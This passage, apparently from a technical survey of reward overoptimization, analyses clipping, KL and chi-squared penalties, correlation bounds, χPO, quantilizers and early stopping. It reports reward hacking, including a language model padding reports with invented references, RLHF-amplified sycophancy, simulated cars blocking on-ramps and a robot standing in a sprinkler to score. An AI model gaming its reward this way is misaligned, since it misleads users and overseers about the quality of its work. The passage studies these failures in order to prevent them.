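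Clipping each answer's reward at a ceiling L makes all answers with U of at least L tie, so the best policy keeps them in the base policy's proportions. As β goes to zero, this policy becomes the base policy restricted to those answers, so the threshold table also gives the results of clipping. With the Pareto error and a ceiling of 3, expected V rises to 1.28, at a divergence of about 2.4 nats. With a ceiling of 100, it rises to only 0.03. Clipping can therefore make a useless optimization useful, but a developer who sees only U can't tell from the rewards which ceiling is right. Clipping also does nothing about the useless output with reward 5 unless the ceiling is well below 5.

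Clipping the reward does little harm when extreme rewards are mostly errors, or when the reward is only a rough training signal. Researchers who train agents on Atari games commonly clip changes in score to the range from −1 to 1. But Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can create a misspecified reward when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. In their example, a stock-trading agent would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses.

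Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 can teach an agent to take a losing trade and refuse a profitable one. Suppose that in 999 cases out of 1,000 a trade gains 1, and in the remaining case it loses 10,000. It loses 9.0 on average, but its clipped reward averages 0.998, almost the highest possible. In 99 cases out of 100 another trade loses 1, and in the remaining case it gains 1,000. This trade gains 9.0 on average, but its clipped reward averages −0.98.

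Clipping only the high rewards avoids the worse of these mistakes. The agent would count the loss of 10,000 in full and refuse the first trade. It would still wrongly refuse the second, because the ceiling cuts a real gain of 1,000 as much as an error of the same size.

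## Do the results hold when the error depends on true utility?

Clipping a reward limits the size of its errors but doesn't stop them from favoring bad answers. In the factorization proof, a light-tailed error cancels only because it is independent of true utility V. Without independence, optimizing a proxy with light-tailed errors can leave V below its starting value, even if the errors average zero at every level of V.

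### Why errors and utility tend to be related

The error is unlikely to be independent of true utility when an answer exploits the reward model. Suppose a grader counts references, and a language model pads its report with invented ones. The padding raises the score and makes the report worse, so large errors come with low utility.

When V and the grader's scores run over the same bounded scale, such as 1 to 10, the error can be independent of V only if it is always zero. The grader cannot overrate a perfect answer or underrate the worst one, so an independent error could never be positive or negative.

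Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured one such relation. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. If errors were independent of utility, the corrections would have the higher average score on every question, apart from sampling noise. But with public reward models, the agreeing responses had the higher average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then sampled answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score. Larger samples made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average, and less likely on the rest.

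The reward models that Kwa and colleagues sampled looked light-tailed, yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) saw true utility fall under heavy optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the dependence between error and true utility also explains this fall. They suggest that answers with high error may activate features of the reward model that are bad for true utility. They allow for other explanations, such as heavy tails that their search missed.

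### Being right on average is not enough

A natural way to weaken independence is to require only that the error average zero at every level of V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. V is standard normal, and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that the expected V of answers with a proxy reward U above a threshold t goes to 0 as t grows.

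The limit is actually 1. An answer with V = v inside the noisy band passes only if its error exceeds t − v, and the probability of that falls roughly like exp(−(t − v)²/8). For large t, answers at the top of the band therefore pass far more often than the others in it. An answer outside the band passes only if V itself exceeds t, which is much rarer. The footnote's point still holds after this correction, because with an independent normal error V would grow without limit.

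The outcome is worse if the error has the same variance of 4 but only where V lies between −2 and −1. By the same argument, the limit is then −1, compared with 0 under the base policy.

| Threshold on U | Expected V, noise where V is between −1 and 1 | Expected V, noise where V is between −2 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | −1.26 |
| 10 | 0.57 | −1.22 |
| 100 | 0.96 | −1.04 |
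| Limit | 1 | −1 |

In the last column, selection works well at first. At a threshold of 2, the policy is 3.5 nats from the base policy and V has risen to 1.57. At a threshold of 5, the policy is 9.2 nats away and V has collapsed. Nothing about the proxy looks alarming beforehand, since its error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of V, and the proxy's correlation with V is 0.80.

A KL penalty gives the same limit. Every answer's weight is multiplied by exp(V/β), and in the noisy band the error also multiplies it by exp(2/β²) on average. All the answers outside the band have a combined weight of at most exp(1/(2β²)). As β shrinks, the band therefore comes to hold nearly all the weight, and the factor exp(V/β) shifts that weight toward the band's top end. In the second example, the optimal policy's expected V is 0.72 at β = 1 and −0.60 at β = 0.5. Light tails therefore don't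 prevent harm when the error isn't independent of V.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for true utility V on a bounded interval and normal errors whose variance depends continuously on V. If the variance is largest at a single value of V, the true utility of the selected answers approaches that value as selection becomes extreme, whether the value is good or bad. For example, an answer with V = 0 and an error with standard deviation 2 scores above 10 about once in 3.5 million attempts, while an answer with V = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 does so about once in 21 million. Once the threshold is high enough, even a slightly larger standard deviation outweighs a higher V.

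They also simulated this with V spread evenly around 0 and up to 512 samples per choice. When the noise was larger for better answers, more samples always helped. When the noise was larger for worse answers, true utility rose and then fell in four of six settings, and in one it ended below random choice. Reward models may well be noisier on bad answers, since they have the least training data on strange and broken text, but that is a guess.

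### Four outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to drop the independence assumption. They sort the results of ever-stricter selection on U into four outcomes.

| Outcome | Correlation of U and V among selected options | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
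| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum |

The labels "weak" and "strong" don't indicate whether V ends above or below its value under the base policy. Both columns of the threshold table count as weak because V has no maximum or minimum there, but V ends above its base-policy value in one column and below it in the other. The strong outcome also meets the definition of the weak one.

Their light-tailed case assumes that V and X are jointly normal with mean 0. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c their covariance. For a high threshold t,

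$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U>t] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;t.$$

The paper's proof takes a page of integrals, but the result also follows from linear regression. For jointly normal variables, the expected V of an option with score u is Cov(U, V)/Var(U) times u. The covariance of U and V is a + c, the variance of U is a + b + 2c, and the average score above a high threshold t is close to t.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the effect stays benign under light-tailed dependence. But their result assumes that V varies more than X. This assumption guarantees a positive numerator, because c is at least −√(ab), which is greater than −a when a > b.

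Without that assumption, the conclusion can reverse. If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the coefficient is −0.5/2 = −0.25. Selecting the top 1% of options by U then lowers expected V from 0 to −0.94, and stricter selection lowers it without limit, which is the strong outcome. With a KL penalty of weight β, expected V changes by (a + c)/β, here −0.5/β, so optimization lowers it however large β is.

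In the jointly normal case, whether optimization helps depends on the sign of the covariance between U and V. Expected X changes by c/a for each unit increase in V. If it falls by more than 1, better options score worse on average. The variance condition is stricter than necessary. For example, if V has variance 1 and X has variance 4, any covariance between X and V above −1 is harmless.

Outside the jointly normal case, neither the variance condition nor the sign of the covariance is enough. With the noise between −2 and −1, the error's variance is 0.54, compared with 1 for V, and the covariance of U and V is positive. V still ends at −1.

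Majka and El-Mhamdi also report that a negative covariance between V and X raises expected V. This is true at a fixed threshold, but the negative covariance also makes U vary less, so the same threshold is stricter. In the following cases, V has variance 1 and X has variance 0.25.

| Covariance of V and X | Coefficient of t | Expected V in the top 1% by U |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.00 | 2.31 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.38 |
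| 0.25 | 0.71 | 2.52 |

For someone who picks the best 1% of options, the order reverses.

### A heavy-tailed error that favors bad options

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed case, V is exponential with mean 1, and worse options tend to have larger errors:

$$\Pr(X>x \mid V=v) = \exp\!\left(-v\left[(x/\eta)^k-1\right]\right)\quad\text{for } x\ge\eta.$$

Averaged over V, the error is Pareto with tail (η/x)^k. With η = 1 and k = 2, the probability that the error exceeds 10 is 0.37 for an option with V = 0.01 and about 10⁻⁴³ for an option with V = 1.

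Among options with an error above x, V is again exponential, but with mean (η/x)^k. At a high threshold t, nearly every option that passes does so because of its error, so expected V falls like (η/t)^k towards 0, its minimum. Strong optimization is therefore worse than none, whereas with an independent Pareto error expected V would only have returned to its base value of 1.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also emphasize a surprising consequence of the formula, which is that V falls faster when the tail is lighter (larger k). At a threshold of 10 with η = 1, expected V is about 0.01 if the tail is 1/x² and about 0.001 if it is 1/x³.

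But this again compares equal thresholds. The fraction of options that pass is also approximately (η/t)^k, so expected V is about the same as the fraction selected, whatever the tail. Selecting the top 1 in 1,000 gives an expected V near 0.001 in both cases, so a lighter tail doesn't bring the harm sooner for a given amount of selection.

The heavy tail isn't essential either. Replacing (x/η)^k with exp(x/2) in the formula, and starting errors at 0, makes the error exponential with mean 2, which is light-tailed. The error still dominates V at high thresholds, and expected V still goes to 0. Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary table lists the benign outcome for light-tailed goals and errors without assuming independence, but their proof covers only the jointly normal case.

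### What could replace independence?

An obvious candidate is a positive covariance between U and V under the base policy, which ensures that a small enough amount of optimization raises V, as in the proof of Goldilocks' Law. Shapira and colleagues prove the same rule for any trait of the answers, such as agreement with the user. But nobody knows in advance how small that amount is.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, whose base probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and whose true utilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward gives 60% weight to utility and 40% to a spurious score, and it is highest for the rare third output. If the spurious scores are 0, 0 and 1, for instance, the proxy rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and their correlation with utility is 0.82. With β = 0.1, expected utility rises from 0.74 to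 0.82. With β = 0.02, it falls to 0.47.

The covariance rule is exact for a gentler update. Suppose each output succeeds with a probability equal to its proxy reward U, and the new policy is trained to imitate only the successes. This multiplies each output's probability by U instead of exp(U/β), so the change in expected V is exactly Cov(U, V)/E[U]. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves a corresponding result for each state of a longer task. In the example, one such step raises expected utility to 0.77. But the guarantee covers only one step, because the covariance changes with the policy. After 19 steps, the third output is as common as the first. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a good proxy, which relies on correlation under the base policy, therefore also needs a suitable limit on optimization.

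A condition on the top scores does better. Suppose that for every threshold t,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V \mid U>t] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[V].$$

This condition means that the answers above any score are on average at least as good as the base policy's answers overall. When it holds, neither the optimal policy under a KL penalty nor keeping the best of N samples can lower expected V below its base value. Both multiply each answer's probability by a weight that increases with U. Any increasing weight is a sum of steps, each of which adds the same amount to the weight of every answer above some threshold. The new policy's expected V is therefore a weighted average of the base value and the averages above the thresholds, none of which is lower than the base value.

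Independent errors always meet this condition, however heavy their tails, because a better answer has a better chance of passing any threshold. With these methods, a heavy tail can prevent optimization from raising V, but V can fall below its value under the base policy only if the error depends on true utility. The footnote's original example meets the condition despite such dependence, but the version with noise between −2 and −1 fails it.

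The condition still allows V to rise and then fall part of the way back. Gui and colleagues rule this out with the stronger assumption that expected V never decreases as an answer's score rank rises. They prove that, under this assumption, taking more samples never lowers expected V. Loosening a KL penalty never lowers it either, because that also moves probability towards higher scores. When errors are independent of V, the assumption holds for every distribution of V if and only if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, which is true of normal errors but not heavy-tailed ones.

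Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim in Theorem 1 of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for any bounded true reward, expected true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once, at a peak or a trough. If this were true, a developer who had seen true reward rise could safely stop increasing N at the first decline. But in the example with noise between −2 and −1, V turns twice. It rises above 0, falls below −1 and then climbs back towards −1. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker statement that V can't turn more often than the curve of expected V against score rank. Stopping at the first decline is therefore safe if that curve has a single peak.

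A designer who knows one source of dependence can correct for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the optimal policy that keeps agreement with false beliefs at the base policy's rate, which amounts to subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer. Suppose 30% of the base policy's answers agree with the user, and their average weight exp(U/β) is three times that of the answers that correct the user. Training would raise agreement to 56%, and a penalty of β ln 3 would bring it back to 30%. They haven't tested this penalty, which needs a detector of agreement that stays reliable when a policy is trained against it.

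Unlike independence, the conditions on top scores are fairly easy to test. A developer can sample many answers to each prompt, rank them by score and check the quality of the top ones. Gui and colleagues did this for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The other six were all in code generation. In one of them, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one reduced the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

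Such a test covers only as much optimization as the number of sampled answers allows. A policy that picks the best of 32 answers is about 2.5 nats from the base policy, and reaching 8 nats would take about 8,100 answers per prompt. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw among the top one in a million answers changes the result of choosing from 1,000 by at most a thousandth of the range of V. The flaw is therefore almost undetectable when choosing from 1,000 answers, but a policy trained on the same reward for long enough may produce mostly answers with that flaw.

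## Do other limits on optimization guarantee more than a KL penalty?

Under a KL penalty, a policy can make a rare flaw much more common while incurring only a small penalty. Other limits penalize this heavily, forbid it, or stop training before it happens. Their guarantees cover heavy-tailed errors and errors that depend on true utility. But they allow less improvement, and most require the designer to know something about the error in advance.

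### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

Where KL divergence averages the log-ratio of new to old probabilities, chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]-1 = \sum_x \frac{(\pi(x)-\pi_0(x))^2}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred produces a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

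This leads to a bound on the error that needs very little. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the error X under the base policy. Both policies' probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting μ from every error doesn't change the difference between their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu = \sum_x \Big[\sqrt{\pi_0(x)}\,(X(x)-\mu)\Big]\left[\frac{\pi(x)-\pi_0(x)}{\sqrt{\pi_0(x)}}\right].$$

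By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The squares of the first factor add up to σ², and those of the second add up to the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[X]-\mu\big| \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The error needs a finite variance, but it doesn't need a light tail, and it may depend on true utility in any way.

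The Pareto error with tail 1/x³ has a variance of 0.75, so by the bound, no policy can raise its mean by 15 with a chi-squared divergence below 300. Two of the policies that raised its mean by 15 had KL divergences of only 0.15 and 0.0003 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and 100 million. Using rarer answers therefore increases the chi-squared divergence, even though it reduces the KL divergence.

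If the error has infinite variance, a policy can again raise the mean error a lot while keeping the chi-squared divergence small, by moving a little probability onto extreme errors. For example, if the probability of an error above x is 1/x^1.5, a policy that raises the probability of errors above 10²⁰ from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ raises the mean error by 300, with a chi-squared divergence of 10⁻⁶.

Limiting chi-squared divergence also restricts real gains in utility. Raising a normally distributed utility by 4 standard deviations takes 8 nats of KL divergence, but a chi-squared divergence of at least 9,000. A chi-squared cap of 100 would limit the gain to about 2.8 standard deviations, while the bound would still let the error rise by 10 of its own standard deviations. When errors are light-tailed, the KL bound is far tighter than the chi-squared bound.

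### What a chi-squared penalty does to a heavy-tailed reward

Suppose the designer subtracts λ times the chi-squared divergence from the proxy reward. The best policy then multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows linearly with its reward:

$$\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{U(x)-\tau}{2\lambda}\right),$$

where τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under a KL penalty the factor is exponential, which is why no optimal policy exists for a heavy-tailed reward at any β. With the linear factor, one exists whenever the reward's variance is finite.

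For example, let V be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the error be independent of V with the same Pareto distribution.

| Weight λ of the penalty | Chi-squared divergence | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.24 | 3.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.045 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 0.0028 | 3,400 | 0.55 |

A strong penalty improves true utility, but a weak one still causes overoptimization because the policy selects extreme errors. As with clipping, the proxy reward doesn't show which setting is best.

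### A guarantee based on correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues build a definition of reward hacking around this kind of bound. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with true reward is r, for some r above 0, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They call such a proxy hackable if a policy that maximizes it has lower true reward than the base policy. This definition is much narrower than that of Skalse and colleagues. The robot's proxy with the hall bonus is hackable under theirs but not under this one, because the policy that maximizes that proxy also maximizes V.

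Let u and v be the rises in expected U and V over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues is

$$v \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(u-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz step to the part of U that V doesn't explain, which has variance 1 − r² when both rewards are rescaled to variance 1. In the first optimized row of the table, r is 0.5, and u and χ² are both 1. The theorem guarantees that V rises by at least 0.13, and the actual rise is 0.25.

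A designer can therefore maximize U minus a multiple of √χ². If the right-hand side of the theorem is above zero at the end of training, true reward has risen, even though nobody measured it during optimization. The base policy scores zero, so the maximum is never negative.

The bound may, however, be no better than zero. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy gets the bound above zero. By their Lemma A.2, the largest possible guarantee at a given divergence grows with r, from 0.27√χ² when r is 0.5 to 0.63√χ² when r is 0.9, although they say in the main text that the bound decreases as r grows.

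### Training against the worst reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same correlation but ask which true reward would be worst for a given policy. They then train the policy to do as well as possible against that reward. Their bound is

$$v \;\ge\; r\,u-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-u^2}.$$

A short geometric derivation shows how the two bounds are related. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so let α be the angle between U and V, with cos α = r. Let ψ be the angle between the change of policy and U, with cos ψ = u/√χ². The angle between the change of policy and V can then be at most α + ψ, which gives

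$$v \;\ge\; \sqrt{\chi^2}\,\cos(\alpha+\psi).$$

Expanding the cosine gives the bound of Liu and colleagues, which guarantees an improvement exactly when α + ψ is below 90 degrees. The earlier bound of Laidlaw and colleagues is positive under the same condition, but it is smaller. The bound of Liu and colleagues therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement for any additional policies, but it gives a better estimate of how much each one gains. In the Pareto example with λ = 0.5, the policy moves in the direction of U, so ψ is zero and the guaranteed rise is 0.25, equal to the true rise.

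The condition is hard to meet when optimization is strong. The following table is for a normally distributed proxy reward and a policy that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the base policy's answers.

| Answers kept | Chi-squared divergence | Rise in U (standard deviations) | Correlation needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Top 10% | 9 | 1.75 | 0.81 |
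| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | 0.963 |
| Top 0.1% | 999 | 3.37 | 0.994 |

Such caution is sometimes warranted. In the earlier example where only bad answers had noise, the proxy had a correlation of 0.80 with V, yet V collapsed when only about one answer in 10,000 passed the threshold. Many other proxies with the same correlation would have been harmless, but a designer who knows only r has to plan for the worst proxy with that correlation.

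Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. In traffic control, for example, the features might be speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. This assumption rules out bizarre worst cases, and the weights under which the policy does worst show the designer which features it is neglecting. In their tests, the method's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

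### Why compare visit counts instead of actions?

In a longer task, a small change in actions can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore measure the divergence between visit counts. They prove that limits on the average divergence between action probabilities can't replace limits on this divergence. For any such limit on action probabilities, and any r below 1, some environment has an r-correlated proxy and a policy that raises the penalized proxy reward but lowers true reward.

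In their construction, the agent occupies a good state and at each step has a small chance of slipping into a bad one that it can't leave. The proxy rates the bad state above the good one. It agrees with V in two other states, which the agent's choices don't affect, often enough to have correlation r with V. With a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and the new policy a 2% chance. The two policies' actions in the good state differ by only 0.004 nats per step, yet the good state's share of the discounted time spent in the good and bad states falls from a half to a third. Moving the discount factor closer to 1 and making slips proportionally rarer can make the divergence per step arbitrarily small while barely changing the shares.

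The result depends on averaging the divergence over steps. The discounted sum of the same KL divergences is never smaller than the KL divergence between visit counts, so it doesn't vanish in this way. A designer who wants to limit actions should therefore limit the total divergence over a run.

The two divergences are equal for a language model that gives one answer to one prompt, because the model makes a single choice. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the discounted sum of KL divergences also matches the visit-count version if each token counts as an action. They expect the difference to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools, since such a model can't determine every next state.

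### What happened when researchers trained with these penalties?

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was shorter commutes. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic flowed freely. In a simulated pandemic, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy prioritized the price of insulin over health. A gridworld robot had to water tomatoes but could also score by standing in a sprinkler that made every plant look watered. In the fifth setting, which involved training a language model, the proxy was a small reward model and the true reward was a larger one.

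Visit counts are hard to compute in large environments, so they trained a discriminator, a network that learns to tell apart the states and actions of the two policies. Its output estimates the logarithm of the probability ratio. They tried many weights for each penalty, with five random seeds per weight. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight. For visit counts, it gives the better of two versions, one comparing only states and the other states with actions.

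| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visit counts | Chi-squared on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.6 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

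Without a penalty, every policy ended up much worse than its base policy. Basing the penalty on visit counts instead of actions helped in all four settings where the two differ. In the glucose simulator, where the action penalty gave no improvement, the visit-count penalty gave a large one. The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker, because KL did better in the pandemic simulator and the gap between them for the language model is half the variation between seeds under KL.

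With the chi-squared penalty, the policy achieved 84% of the gain from training on the true reward in traffic and 86% in glucose control, but only 16% in the pandemic simulator.

These figures overstate how well all the penalties work, because choosing the best weight required the true reward. Liu and colleagues make this criticism, and instead choose r by the policy's return under the worst reward that fits. They concede that nobody has a principled way to choose r. Across the same five settings, their policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with the earlier method, which is unsurprising because they trained for worst-case return. Their policies' true rewards were competitive.

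Their more useful finding concerns the discriminator, which the original method updated only a few times per round of training. As a result, it underestimated how unusual the policy's behavior had become. Some policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never did, which makes the true chi-squared divergence infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits. How well a penalty protects the designer therefore depends on how accurately the divergence is estimated.

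### Learning a reward from a fixed set of comparisons

So far the size of the error has been an assumption. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) derive it from the amount of data. They consider a fixed set of n human comparisons between answers sampled from the base policy. A reward model fitted to this data has an average squared error, ε², that shrinks roughly like 1/n. But this average is over the base policy's answers, so it can be small even when the error is large on an answer that the base policy almost never gives.

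The Cauchy–Schwarz step bounds a new policy's expected error by about ε√χ², apart from a small term for the base policy's own error. A penalty of βχ² eventually outgrows this bound, and the difference ε√χ² − βχ² never exceeds ε²/(4β). A KL penalty gives no such guarantee, because √χ² can be very large while KL is close to zero.

χPO changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that fits a policy to human comparisons without first training a separate reward model. DPO treats β times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities as the reward implied by the policy. χPO adds the ratio itself to the logarithm, which amounts to penalizing both chi-squared and KL divergence.

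Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most a constant times √(C/n). Here C is 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy (the paper defines this divergence with an extra factor of one half). The data therefore only has to cover the policy the designer hopes to match, an assumption called single-policy coverage. For the base policy, C is 1, so training is unlikely to make the policy much worse than it was at the start. Comparable guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every policy the model could represent.

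The paper illustrates the difference with an example in which one safe answer has base probability 1/2 and true utility 1/2. Two rare answers each have base probability 1/(2n), one with true utility 1 and the other with 0. All other answers have true utility 0. With n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the data can't show which of the two is good.

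Suppose the reward model's estimate is wrong. The base policy's expected utility is 0.255. With β = 0.1, the KL penalty puts 60% of the probability on the worthless rare answer, and expected utility falls to 0.20. The combined penalty puts 3% there, and expected utility rises to 0.47. The same β isn't equally strict for both penalties, but the combined penalty still does better when each has its best β, with an expected utility of 0.48 compared with 0.42 for the KL penalty. Neither penalty reliably leads to the good rare answer, for which C is 200, and the guarantee doesn't help with answers that the data doesn't cover.

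Huang and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline's. At a standard setting, β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, which is no real difference. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO won 0.5%. The main benefit of χPO was that its performance fell far less when β was badly chosen.

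The theorem also requires that the model can represent the optimal penalized policy, and that the chance a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference in the answers' utilities. "True utility" then means whatever utility the raters' choices reflect. If the raters consistently prefer flattery, the guarantee applies to a utility that is higher for flattering answers. If the raters' preferences don't come from a single utility, Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is no longer enough for any algorithm.

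### Capping how much likelier any outcome can become

When rewards run from 0 to R, the combined penalty can multiply an answer's base probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β. Under a KL penalty, the factor can reach about exp(R/β). With R = 5 and β = 0.1, these limits are 51 and 5 × 10²¹. The useless output with reward 5 and base probability 2 in 10²², which made up over half of the answers under the KL penalty, would have a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰ under the combined penalty.

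A designer can also impose such a cap directly. Let H be any harm that is never negative. If no outcome becomes more than k times likelier than under the base policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[H] = \sum_x \pi(x)H(x) \;\le\; k\sum_x \pi_0(x)H(x) = k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[H].$$

This requires no assumptions about the proxy or about the tail or variance of the harm. It only requires that k times the base policy's average harm be tolerable.

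Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, are designed to respect a cap of this kind. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible outcomes by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction 1/k, so every outcome in that fraction becomes k times as likely. No other policy within the cap has a higher expected proxy reward.

Choosing the best of n samples also caps the probability of each answer. An answer can be chosen only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. So best-of-n sampling can't multiply the expected harm by more than n. At the same cap, it raises the proxy reward a little less than a quantilizer does. If the proxy reward is normally distributed, the best of 100 samples averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1% averages 2.67.

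The cap is much stricter than the KL limit it implies. A quantilizer with k = 2,981 has a KL divergence of 8 nats from the base policy. If the base policy gives a certain kind of answer one time in a million, the quantilizer gives it at most 0.3% of the time, whereas some other policies with the same divergence give it 63% of the time.

To choose k, the designer has to weigh the proxy's gain against the possible harm. Suppose V = U − H, where U is normal with standard deviation 1, and the base policy's average harm is 0.001.

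| Cap k | Rise in U | Largest possible harm | Guaranteed change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.01 | +1.75 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 0.1 | +2.57 |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 1 | +2.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

The gain in U grows slowly with k, while the possible harm grows in proportion to k, so a moderate cap gives the best guarantee. Finding that cap requires estimating the average harm, which is difficult if the harm is rare. If a disaster does 1,000 units of harm and happens once in a million answers, the average harm is 0.001 units per answer, but a sample of a thousand answers would almost certainly contain no disaster.

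The cap limits rare good outcomes as much as rare bad ones. If the base policy produces a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with k = 1,000 produces it at most once in a million.

Limiting how much likelier a policy can make each action is also weaker than applying the same limit to the whole sequence of actions. A policy that at most doubles the probability of any action at each of ten steps can make some sequences 1,024 times as likely. As with KL penalties, the guarantee is relative to the base policy, so if that policy is a learned imitator, the guarantee depends on how much harm the imitator does, not how much the people it imitates do.

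### Stopping when the path turns

Early stopping doesn't need a trusted base policy. V can begin to fall only where the path of steepest ascent meets a face of the polytope of visit counts and changes direction. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses this fact to derive a rule for choosing the change of direction at which to stop.

The rule uses the same geometry as the correlation bounds, with ordinary distances between visit counts. Let θ be the angle between U and V, after removing the differences between them that no policy can affect. If a segment of the path makes an angle ψ with U, it makes an angle of at most θ + ψ with V. So V can't fall along the segment while θ + ψ is at most 90 degrees. Each turn makes the ascent of U less steep, which increases ψ. Training should therefore stop as soon as

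$$\frac{\text{gain in } U}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin\theta \times (\text{steepest possible gain in } U).$$

(The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but it is correct in Corollary 1.) At that point, some true utility within the angle θ of the proxy would start to fall. Along a path of steepest ascent, no other stopping point has a better worst case.

In an example with a single choice among outcomes A, B and C, the proxy rewards U are 3, 2 and 0, the true utilities are 2, 3 and 0, and the angle θ is 38 degrees. Training starts with equal probabilities and first moves in the direction of U, until C has probability 0, A has 0.6 and B has 0.4. This raises the expected true utility V from 1.67 to 2.4. The next segment would move probability from B to A, at an angle of 71 degrees to U. That angle and θ add up to more than 90 degrees, so the rule stops training there. Continuing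 would have lowered V to 2.

If the true utilities were instead 2.71, 0.14 and 0, the angle to the proxy would again be 38 degrees, so the rule would stop at the same point. V would have risen from 0.95 to 1.69, but continuing would have raised it to 2.71. The designer would lose 58% of the possible gain to guard against the other utility.

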